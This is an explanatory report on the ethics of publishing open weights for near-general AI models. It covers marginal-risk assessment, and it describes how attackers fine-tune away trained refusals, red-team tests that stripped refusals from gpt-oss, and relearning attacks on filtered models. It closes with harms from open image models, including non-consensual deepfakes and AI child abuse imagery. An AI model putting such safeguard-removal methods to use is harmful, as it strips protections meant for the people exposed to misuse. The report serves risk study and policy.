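# The Ethics of Openly Releasing AI Models That Approach General Intelligence

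## What releasing a near-general model's weights involves

Openly releasing an AI model means publishing its weights so that anyone can download them. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they make up nearly all of the model. Anyone with the weights, freely available software and enough computing hardware can run, copy and change the model without asking permission. Developers have published the weights of language models for years, but the ethics of doing so have become harder to judge because the best published models now trail the best private ones by only months, and both can do work that until recently took a skilled professional.

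A language model is a very long calculation. It turns text into numbers, combines them with the weights in one layer after another, and produces a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. The weights start out random. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that would have made the prediction slightly better. Later rounds reward the model for finishing tasks, such as writing code that passes its tests. Nobody writes abilities into the weights by hand, and no block of them is labelled for chemistry or politeness.

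Inference means running the finished model to get answers. Fine-tuning means training it further, usually on a small set of examples and for a tiny fraction of the original cost. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its own style of medical notes. The same procedure can teach a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, because refusal is also a trained behavior stored in the weights.

### From hosted access to full publication

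Companies and journalists often call these models "open-source", which usually overstates what the developer has published. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves that term for models released with their training data and code as well as their weights, such as OLMo, which he helped to build at the research institute Ai2. Better-known families such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are only open-weight. The difference matters for checking a developer's work because, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out, outsiders cannot rebuild a model from scratch without the data and code. The looser usage persists in articles such as People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), which says that "open source", for AI models, primarily means open weights.

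Irene Solaiman, an AI policy researcher, described degrees of openness in 2023 as a gradient of release, and Zhang (2026) draws a similar scale in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. At the closed end, a company keeps the model for its own staff. Hosted access lets the public use the model through a website or app, and an API (a connection between programs) lets customers' software send requests to the model on the developer's servers. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models are available only in these two ways. More open releases include the weights, and the most open also include the data and code. Developers can also choose an intermediate option, such as giving the weights only to users who meet certain conditions.

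Some of these steps matter much more than others. A developer that hosts its model can update the filters, close an account or shut the model down, but once it publishes the weights, it can do none of this to copies other people hold. Zhang therefore puts the critical boundary at the release of the weights. Publishing the data and code as well helps people study the model and build others like it, but adds comparatively little to what they can do with this one.

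Weights normally come with a licence, and some licences set conditions. Lambert gives two examples from Chinese models. Kimi K3's licence requires companies that sell access to the model to have a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million, and GLM-5.3's requires companies above $10 billion to go through a security review. Courts have tested few such terms. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that people in China used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes although the licence forbade it. A licence can restrain a large company with lawyers and a reputation to lose, but it does much less to stop a criminal who has already decided to break more serious rules.

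### What the developer gives up

Zhang, following earlier work by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, lists five properties that set downloadable models apart. Three are benefits: more people get access, users can customise the model more deeply, and they can run and adapt it on their own machines. The other two are losses of control, since the developer cannot withdraw the model or monitor how people use it. All five follow from other people holding the file, so a developer cannot get the benefits without losing control.

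Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot recall them. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub* counted about 410,000 downloads of GLM-5.3 soon after its release. Some of those will be repeats, so the count is not the number of users, but a developer that changed its mind at that point could not have found the copies or deleted them. Modified versions spread too. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026), reported more than 170,000 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face, the main website for publishing open models. If the developer finds a dangerous flaw in its model, it can publish a corrected version and ask people to switch, but those who like the flaw will keep the old one.

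The developer also cannot monitor how people use the released model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can notice when one account asks for the pieces of a cyberattack over several weeks, and close that account. When the model runs on someone else's machine, the developer gets no such record. Some monitoring is still possible, because many people use open-weight models through commercial hosting companies, which can keep logs and enforce their own rules. But a user who expects a host to object can choose a less strict one, or rent hardware and run the model privately.

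People who download a model's weights can remove its safeguards. Some safeguards, such as programs that scan requests and answers, sit outside the model, and a downloader can leave them out. Others, such as trained refusals, are in the weights, and Özcan and colleagues describe fine-tuning them away as cheap and easy. They add that well-meaning users sometimes weaken a model's safety training by accident when they fine-tune it for a harmless purpose, and that standard tests often miss the change. A judgement about a release therefore has to consider how other people could change the model, since the result may differ a good deal from what the developer tested.

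Finally, released weights are immediately available worldwide. Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads over a year on Hugging Face, an American platform. Released models also influence the models that other developers train. Hu Dingkun (2026) reports in *开源AI的竞争不是“零和博弈”* that the American company Thinking Machines Lab trained its model Inkling 2 Small partly on records of Kimi K3's reasoning. A company in Beijing that publishes weights thus affects people in countries where it has no customers or office and answers to no regulator.

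### Why breadth makes the choice harder

"General intelligence" has no settled definition, but a developer may still have to decide whether to release a model's weights. Here, a near-general model means one that can do most intellectual work at or near the level of a skilled person, including long tasks on its own. The important parts of this definition are the range of work the model can do and how long it can work unaided.

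Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot AI's successor to Kimi K3, is a fair example of a near-general model. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes a final stage of training that covered hundreds of subject areas at once. In one internal test, the model built a simulator of human walking on top of an anatomical model with 402 muscle components. It worked through 167 missions, diagnosing failures and revising the controller, until a simulated body that had been collapsing within seconds could walk for 11.2 seconds. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of realistic programming tasks, it scored 65.7 per cent, just behind the 66.4 per cent of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It still failed about a third of those tasks, so it is approaching general intelligence but has not reached it.

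Breadth matters morally because one file contains all of these abilities. A chemical supplier can sell fertiliser without selling nerve-agent precursors, but a developer can't separate a model's useful abilities from its dangerous ones as easily. The knowledge a model uses to find a flaw in a program for its owner to repair is mostly the same knowledge an intruder needs. Zhang makes the same point about biology and chemistry, where the skills that give frontier models their commercial and scientific value also seem to be the dangerous ones.

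Z.ai, for example, built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* records that Z.ai attributed every gain to further training. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a coding model with "emergent" cyber capabilities. Citing Z.ai's documentation, Cornelißen (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the score on ExploitBench, a test of cyber skills, rose from 24.4 to 54.4, and that these abilities grew faster than the company had expected.

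A developer can try to leave harmful capabilities out of a model, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training data and practice environments but kept general coding. It also trained a similar version without the removals for comparison. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, the older Kimi K3 solved 33.3 per cent of the tasks, the unfiltered new version 90.5 per cent, and the filtered version that Moonshot released 81 per cent.

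Filtering doubled the share of hacking tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, and the released model still codes about as well as Claude Opus 5.5. But filtering removed only 9.5 of the 57.2 points that the unfiltered version had gained over Kimi K3, about a sixth. Most of the rise in hacking skill seems to have come with general improvement, so a developer that releases an excellent coding model should expect it to be good at hacking too. Moonshot's comparison also does not show how quickly someone could restore the missing skill by fine-tuning. Filtering may work better in fields where the dangerous knowledge is rarer and more specialised than it is in programming, so one experiment is not enough to conclude that dangerous skills can never be separated from general ability.

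### The leading open-weight models at the end of 2026

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, and Z.ai, a Chinese company also known as Zhipu, make the models that have drawn most of the attention. Moonshot's Kimi K3, published in July 2026, set off a political dispute in the United States over whether to restrict such models. In early November, TechNode reported that anyone could deploy K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro (*Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Several other developers published large models within days of that release. The main European one was Mistral's Large 4, which has 1 trillion parameters (Stanciuc, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026), and Hu lists others by Tencent and Thinking Machines Lab.

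| Model | Developer | Country | Weights public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | China | 27 July 2026 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | China | 28 August 2026 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral AI | France | 29 October 2026 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | China | 4 November 2026 |
| Hunyuan 4 | Tencent | China | 4 November 2026 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines Lab | United States | 5 November 2026 |

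None of the biggest models runs on a home computer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, of which, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, it uses 104 billion at a time. This reduces computation but saves little memory, because the next word may need different weights, so the whole file has to be available. The file takes up 1.56 terabytes, about a hundred times the memory of an ordinary 16-gigabyte laptop. Eight of Nvidia's B300 accelerators, specialised chips with 288 gigabytes of memory each, can just about run it. Moonshot recommends 64 or more for production use, according to Yotta Labs' *Kimi K3 Hardware Requirements* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same number of weights, so it should need a roughly similar amount of hardware. GLM-5.3 needs less. Cornelißen puts its minimum at 217 gigabytes, which a very well-equipped workstation can hold, though he still calls the hurdle brutal.

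The need for this hardware keeps casual users from running the largest models privately, but it is a weak safeguard against anybody with money, because data centres rent out such machines. Most users don't need to own or rent any, because they can use a model through a hosting platform. The Chinese technology outlet 字母榜, in *中国开源模型三连击，梁文锋开最后一枪？* (2026), named five such platforms, including Together AI and DigitalOcean, that offered Kimi K3 almost as soon as its weights were released.

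The companies in this debate have money at stake. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* describes a letter in which Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of others urged Washington not to restrict open weights. Nvidia sells the chips that run these models, whoever made them. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, did not sign. Its chief executive said he had never advocated a ban and conceded that one would shield his company from competition. These financial interests do not refute either side's arguments, but they are a reason to ask for evidence.

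### The decision and the order of its questions

A developer that has finished a near-general model has to decide whether to publish its weights now, in their current form, or do something else with them. The order of the questions matters because some answers make other questions unnecessary or change what they mean. The first question is what the release would add to what people can already do. If attackers already have an equally good tool, this developer can neither cause nor prevent much of the supposed harm. If the release does add something, the next question is who would be harmed, and then who would benefit and what they would lose if the weights were restricted. Many of the people exposed to the risk will never use the model, so the developer also has to ask whether they must agree to it and how they could.

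Once the developer has identified the harms, benefits and claims to consent, it can compare open release with staged and restricted access. Because open release is irreversible, the developer needs a defensible way to choose while still unsure of the answer. It must also decide how much it matters that a rival may publish a similar model soon. This is sometimes a sound argument for release, but it is easy to abuse. Someone must also be accountable for the harm if the decision turns out badly. Z.ai faced these problems in August 2026, when it first withheld the weights of GLM-5.3 and then published them two weeks later.

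## Find out what the release adds to what people can already do

Someone who wants to break into a company's network can already use older open-weight models, free hacking tools and published research. A new release adds harm only to the extent that it lets people do more than those tools allow, or do the same things sooner, more cheaply or more often. This added harm is the release's marginal risk, which is the expected harm if the developer publishes the weights minus the expected harm if it does not. Both estimates include the effects of every other tool available at the time. The marginal risk of a very dangerous model can therefore be low if an equally dangerous one is already public, while even a modest model can add a lot of risk if it is the first of its kind that runs on a laptop.

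### The steps of the assessment

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) introduced the account of marginal risk usually used in the debate over open weights. It adapts threat modelling from computer security into six steps. The assessor first identifies the threat and the people behind it, the risk that exists without open models, and the defences already in place. The assessor then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, asks how easily people could defend against the added risk, and sets out the uncertainties and assumptions.

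One case Kapoor and colleagues worked through is altered sexual imagery of people who have not consented to it. The people who make it are mostly individuals and online groups targeting acquaintances and public figures. Before open models existed, people had long used Photoshop for this, and a single bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 such images with cruder technology. Social media platforms already had ways of taking the images down. Open image models made the problem worse because people could fine-tune them to depict a particular person, then pass the result to others who had no skill. Defence is hard because the models run on an ordinary laptop, though authorities can still go after the specially tailored versions and the channels that spread them. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable.

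Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws. Attackers had used other tools for this for years, defenders could use the same tools, and the researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models. They also listed the assumptions behind this judgment, including that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Because the judgment dates from February 2024, anyone relying on it now would have to check that assumption again, which is a good reason to include the last step.

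Much of the disagreement over particular releases comes from comparing the model with different things. An assessor can compare it with web search, with the best open-weight model already available, or with the same model behind an API. Almost any capable model adds something beyond web search, but it may add very little beyond the best existing open-weight model. The comparison with an API depends on how well the API's safeguards work, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed releases are safe. The most useful comparison for a developer is with what it would actually do if it didn't release the weights. If it would sell hosted access with weak filters, some of the harm would happen anyway.

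The assessor also has to specify what kind of attacker they are considering. Zhang proposes doing this before testing begins, using six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A troubleshooting tip that a state laboratory would find trivial might help a novice fix a failed experiment, so how much the model adds can depend on the attacker.

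### Testing the model as an attacker would alter it

Developers often report how reliably a new model refuses dangerous requests. For an open-weight model, that figure describes only the version the developer released. Most people could not remove the refusals themselves, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that one professional team can strip a model's safeguards and republish the result for everyone else. The developer therefore has to estimate what the most capable plausible attacker could get out of the weights.

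OpenAI tried this before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of several million dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch. They then played the attacker, using OpenAI's best training methods on the larger version of the model. Further training nearly eliminated refusals of unsafe requests without reducing general ability. They also trained the model to search the web and solve biology problems, and separately to solve hacking challenges.

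The biology results show why it matters which version gets tested. On a set of free-response questions about creating biological threats, the release version scored zero because it declined to answer, while the altered version beat the expert baseline of about 20 per cent. The altered version still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the researchers tested without its refusals, on one of the company's biology tests and lower on the others. On four tests from SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it roughly matched o3 on average and scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight rival, with web browsing. OpenAI had already placed o3 below its "High" threshold, the point at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat.

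Training on 264 hacking challenges made little difference. The altered model's gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, and no model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little biological capability but would not substantially advance the frontier. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

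This was a much better test than counting refusals, but its comparisons were uneven. The researchers did not alter the rival open-weight models in the same way, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead. But a real attacker might get more from the model than they did by building better supporting software or training it on the hazardous texts that OpenAI had filtered out. For a fair estimate, researchers would need to modify and test the new model and its substitutes in the same ways, as an attacker would.

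Most of the failures in the cyber test came from mismanaging time, misusing tools and giving up too early, and had little to do with hacking knowledge. These are weaknesses in carrying out long tasks, the area where near-general models have improved most. A developer in late 2026 who reuses the method therefore can't rely on the earlier result for reassurance. Even a new test would prove less if it found no danger than if it found some. Zhang cites the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe.

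### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

If an attacker can undo what a developer adds after training, the developer can try leaving dangerous material out of the training data. OpenAI tried a mild version of this with gpt-oss, cutting several sources of biology text by roughly half. The model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full amount.

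In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered training data much more thoroughly. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or word fragments). A program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspect words. In the strictest version, the researchers dropped all of these, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main training set. In another, a small classifier rechecked some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the total computation, and the models did no worse on unrelated subjects. They did no better than chance on questions about weapons-related biology when they had to judge possible answers one at a time.

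The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning the knowledge through 10,000 training steps, whereas attackers can usually undo safeguards added after training within several hundred steps. Harmless fine-tuning did not bring the knowledge back either, so an ordinary customer would be unlikely to restore it by accident.

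But each attack took only about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips, a tiny fraction of the budget that Wallace and colleagues gave their hypothetical attacker. The models were also small. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights. O'Brien and colleagues therefore showed that filtering works far better than earlier methods against a low-budget attack on a small model, but not that it would stop a well-funded attacker with a large one.

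Filtering also fails when somebody gives the model the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from biology abstracts, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstracts. Another method, which scrambles the model's internal processing of the dangerous topic, prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. Having a model read the right paper may help an attacker a lot if they can find the paper but not understand it, but it adds little if they can do both.

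Later results are similar. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that removing viral proteins from the training data of specialised biology models made them worse at virus-related tasks, with a greater effect on larger models. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went beyond filtering and repeatedly pushed a model away from medical knowledge while it was still learning everything else. To match an unfiltered model, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text as after filtering alone, though they measured this only in a model with 1 billion weights.

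Filtering is thus a good way to reduce marginal risk where the dangerous knowledge is specialised and the attacker has little money. It is less effective against hacking. Moonshot found that its filtered Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its hacking skill. Nobody yet has a settled way to measure how well such protection lasts, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists testing under realistic tampering as an unsolved problem.

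### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Closed models are the obvious substitute for a new open-weight model, so it helps to know how their capabilities compare. The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 study *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the hacking abilities of two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with those of closed models released before them.

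AISI tested each model on 70 narrow tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each task. Eighteen tasks were suitable for a technical person with little security experience, and eight needed an expert with at least ten years of experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models from four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

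AISI also tested the models on simulated networks. One requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older, while V4-Pro did worse than a weaker closed model of similar age. Together, the two kinds of test give a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months AISI measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

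The American government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), also found GLM-5.2 close to Opus 4.6 on hacking. In overall ability, it placed GLM-5.2 near GPT-5.2, which is about six months older. Because two government bodies got similar results with separate tests, the short lag is less likely to be a quirk of AISI's tasks.

Price also affects marginal risk, because an attacker who can afford more attempts will succeed more often. AISI estimated that a long run on a simulated network would cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. These are list prices, and AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so real costs could differ.

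AISI acknowledges several limits to its measurement. The simulated networks had no active defenders and few of the alarms a real company would have, and AISI considers those results weaker evidence because it used only a handful of networks. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The result covers only hacking, and it doesn't predict whether open-weight models will quickly match the unusually large jumps AISI saw in two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April 2026. The tests also predate the release of Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

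The lag between closed and open-weight models does not measure marginal risk. Even if a closed model could already do the same things, an open-weight release lets people do them without the developer's controls. It is better to compare the release with the strongest open-weight model already available, together with whatever attackers can in practice get out of closed ones. The lag is most useful as a warning time, since it suggests how soon a new closed capability may be available to anyone with the hardware.

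### Who already has a substitute

Even with a perfect measure of the gap between models, we would not know how long a particular person has to wait for an equivalent. A government agency might steal a closed model's weights or buy access through an intermediary, while a volunteer who maintains free software probably can't. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a simple model of this difference.

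Suppose the developer keeps its weights private. Each group of people then obtains an adequate substitute at some constant rate, written λ, by whatever routes it has. The probability that a member of the group still has no substitute after *t* years is e<sup>−λt</sup>. Release gives everybody the model immediately, so it makes a difference at time *t* only to those who would still have been without one. If *q* is the model's usefulness to the group, then:

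added capability = *q* × e<sup>−λt</sup>

Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 a year for skilled attackers and 0.70 for defenders. A rate of 0.95 does not mean a 95 per cent chance within the year. It means an average wait of 1.05 years, and about a 61 per cent chance of having a substitute after one year. Defenders wait 1.43 years on average. Setting *q* at 1 for everyone, so that 1 stands for the model's full usefulness, the formula gives these additions:

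| Time after the decision | Skilled attackers | Defenders | Casual attackers with no substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.62 | 0.70 | nearly 1 |
| 1 year | 0.39 | 0.50 | nearly 1 |
| 2 years | 0.15 | 0.25 | nearly 1 |

After a year, release has added about 0.39 of the model's capability to skilled attackers and 0.50 to defenders. It adds the most to casual attackers, whose acquisition rate is close to zero. A common argument for release is that dangerous people will get the technology anyway. This argument fails for a bored teenager or petty fraudster who would never have found a substitute, but it may hold for a foreign intelligence service, and it gets stronger as the years pass.

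Default safeguards could still deter some of those casual users, even if experts can remove them. In the baseline, Commey assumes that these safeguards deter 62 per cent of opportunistic misuse. That figure is illustrative and would fall if versions without safeguards became as easy to find as the original.

The acquisition rates are illustrative too, and which group gains more from release depends on them. In another of Commey's cases, attackers acquire substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5, so release adds 0.82 to the attackers and 0.22 to the defenders. Commey's baseline also makes the model slightly more useful to skilled attackers (1.10) than to defenders (0.95), which narrows the gap at one year to about 0.43 for attackers and 0.47 for defenders. A larger addition for defenders does not by itself make a release worthwhile, because the groups may do very different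 amounts of good or harm with what they get.

Several of the assumptions are doubtful for near-general models. Commey treats access as all or nothing, although a substitute may be good enough for finding software flaws and useless for running a whole attack. The table depends on people being able to use a released model at once, which a small hospital can't do with a 1.56-terabyte file. The most troublesome assumption is that each group finds its substitute independently. When a rival publishes a comparable model, attackers and defenders get it on the same day, and the difference in their waiting times disappears. Large open-weight releases now come only weeks apart, so this may be the most common way to get a substitute.

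Nobody has measured the real rates. Commey lists six missing quantities, including how long skilled attackers need to find a substitute and how many people could attack only because of an easy public download. A developer can't use the model to decide whether to release, but it can help expose a vague argument. A developer that says "attackers already have this" should be able to name the attackers, their substitute and the date by which they would have it.

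### Small increments that add up

The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that successive releases can add up to a large increase in total risk even if each increase looks acceptable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give this warning in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Wallace and colleagues raise the same worry about their own method and say that developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

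Each release becomes part of the next one's baseline, so a series of small increases in risk can add up to a large one. If each new model raised the yearly chance of a serious attack by a tenth, every developer could truthfully call its own contribution small. But after six releases the chance would have risen by 77 per cent, and the seventh developer would measure its model against that higher level. The first section's table lists six large open-weight releases in little more than three months. They did not each raise the danger by a tenth, but they show that the baseline can move several times a year.

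Marginal risk is still the right quantity to estimate, despite this objection. A developer deciding whether to publish needs to know what its own decision would change, and that doesn't include the harm that earlier releases made possible. But the objection does defeat the rule that any small addition is acceptable, because that rule would allow small additions to continue indefinitely.

Developers could compare each new model with the tools available on a fixed date, say the start of 2025, as well as with those available now. That would show how small increases add up over successive releases. But the fixed comparison becomes less useful for deciding whether to release a particular model as time passes. By 2028, every model might look alarming beside the tools of early 2025, including one that duplicated something already public. Defences improve too, so the assessor would have to record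 them alongside the attackers' tools.

Another fix is for regulators or developers to set a level of capability that should not be available without safeguards, however small the last step towards it. OpenAI's "High" threshold could serve this purpose in biology. Such a limit would keep small steps from adding up indefinitely, but it raises a question of fairness, because the developer that takes the last small step faces the whole restriction, while earlier developers took larger steps freely. The limit is also much less effective once somebody has released a model that exceeds it, because withholding an equivalent model then prevents less harm, although whether that excuses the next release is a separate moral question.

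Using the three measures together seems better than choosing one. The current comparison estimates what this release would change, and the fixed comparison shows how much all the releases have changed so far. The total limit sets the point beyond which adding little is no longer enough reason to publish. A developer near that limit should have to show that the existing substitute is equivalent for the attackers in question, including in price and ease of use.

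### Why open weights need stricter thresholds

In a November 2026 framework written for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, Tse and colleagues build several of these ideas into a release procedure. They ask developers to test deliberately altered versions of a model, compare them with existing tools, and periodically review whether cumulative trends mean the threshold should change. They also say an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

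They consider four factors: the model's capability, the setting in which people use it, the range of people who might cause harm, and society's ability to withstand that harm. For open weights, capability means what a well-resourced attacker could extract through fine-tuning. A closed developer can control part of the setting and turn some users away, so the same capability leads to less harm. An open developer can do neither, so it needs a wider margin of safety at the start.

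Suppose tests show that a hosted model can help a competent programmer attack a poorly defended network. Its developer might reasonably release it with monitoring, identity checks and a plan to withdraw the feature. If the risk is tolerable only because of those safeguards, the same test result doesn't justify publishing the weights. Open release has to meet a stricter threshold because it removes the safeguards, not because open models are inherently suspect.

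The framework sorts releases into three zones. A model belongs in the green zone, and can be published in full, only if the risk is broadly acceptable even after somebody removes its safeguards or retrains it. In the yellow zone the developer restricts or stages access, and in the red zone it suspends the release. Tse and colleagues leave the exact thresholds to an overall judgement of the four factors, which gives a developer considerable room to reach the answer it wants. Z.ai publishes open weights, so it has an interest in where the thresholds are set.

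One of their rules also fits poorly with the rest. They recommend lighter testing the further a model falls below the closed frontier. That is sensible for a small model that adds nothing. But the frontier moves, and a model well below the best closed one may still be the strongest that anybody can run without supervision. The amount of testing should also depend on how the model compares with those people can already run that way.

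## Find out who would bear the harm

Two releases can add the same total harm but hurt very different people. One might cost a million bank customers a few dollars each, while the other ruins a few hundred lives. In both cases, most of the victims would have neither developed nor downloaded the model.

To find out who would bear the harm, the developer can take one kind of misuse at a time and trace who loses what. If a criminal uses a model to lock a hospital's computers, the hospital loses money, but patients may lose more when surgeons postpone their operations, and taxpayers or insurers may have to pay for the damage. At each step, the developer needs to know how many people lose, how much each of them loses, and whether they can protect themselves or recover. It also has to distinguish harm that people have already suffered from harm that somebody expects, because the evidence for the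 two is very different.

### Sexual images of women and children

The best-documented harm from open weights comes from image generators. These are much narrower than near-general models, but they have been public long enough for researchers to see who gets hurt. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) dates a step change in misuse to the arrival of open image models in 2021 and 2022.

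*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 versions of image models that their makers had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a model-sharing website. Nearly all of them produce realistic pictures of one particular person, and together they had been downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022. The paper also reports a manual review of the more popular versions of two open model families on Civitai and Hugging Face. Of the 2,083 that depicted real people, 96 per cent depicted women.

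Many of the women were actors or musicians, but not all of them were famous. More than 1,000 of the "Celebrity" models carried an Instagram tag, and one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers there. Some makers needed only about 20 photographs and a good home computer, so almost anyone who posts pictures of themselves could be a target.

These counts of models don't show how many sexual images people made. Makers tagged about one model in seven "sexy" and well under 1 per cent "nude" or "nsfw", but Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, so makers had a reason not to state a sexual purpose. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examined demand, using 4,847 requests for which Civitai users had offered payment. Real people were the subject of 323 requests, 289 of them for women. Only 24 of the 323 were classed as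 explicit. In four cases the requester claimed the person was themselves or their spouse, which nobody could check.

Hawkins and colleagues also found a jump in new "Celebrity" models in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released an open image model called Flux. By December, 44 per cent of the new add-ons for Flux on Civitai depicted real people. Older open image models could already depict real people, so the jump suggests that a better model still added harm, although the practice was growing anyway.

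The people depicted can do little about copies. Civitai announced a ban on models of real people in May 2025, citing new laws and pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Users organised to save the models before they were removed, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that more than 5,000 of them ended up on Hugging Face. A woman who had finally got one site to remove a model of her would have had to repeat the process with the next site.

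Children are victims too. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that works to find and remove child abuse images, assessed 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, according to its report *Harm without limits* (2026). Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 a year earlier. Girls appeared in 97 per cent of the images for which analysts recorded the child's sex. In the first half of 2026, the foundation assessed 6,310 images, 40 per cent more images than in the whole of 2025. According to bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026), they showed children aged 7 to 13, mostly girls, but the foundation's *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found* mentions some under two.

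The trend is less smooth than that 40 per cent suggests. The combined total of images and videos rose by 14 per cent in 2025, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), which implies about 7,000 items in 2024, nearly all of them still images. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, gives 4,512 still images for 2025, so the number seems to have fallen that year, perhaps because offenders had turned to video, and then risen again. The images do not each show a different child, because some people make large sets of pictures of the same one, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*.

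Some of these children are survivors of earlier abuse. One, whom the foundation calls Olivia, was abused from the age of three until she was eight by someone she trusted. She is now in her twenties, and offenders have trained image models on the old pictures of her and shared those models for free. Other victims are child actors, young influencers and schoolchildren. In a 2023 case in Spain, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward after boys made or shared fake nude pictures of them.

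Figures based on children's own reports are larger, but they cover every kind of tool, so they can't all be attributed to open weights. UNICEF (2026) cites a study in which at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries said that someone had turned pictures of them into sexual deepfakes in the past year. In some countries, as many as 1 child in 25 said this. In the first half of 2026, children in Britain filed 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed were at least partly fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*. To Vima's *UNICEF Warns 1 Million Children Exposed to AI Deepfakes* describes how Grok, a chatbot hosted by its developer, also circulated sexual images of women and children.

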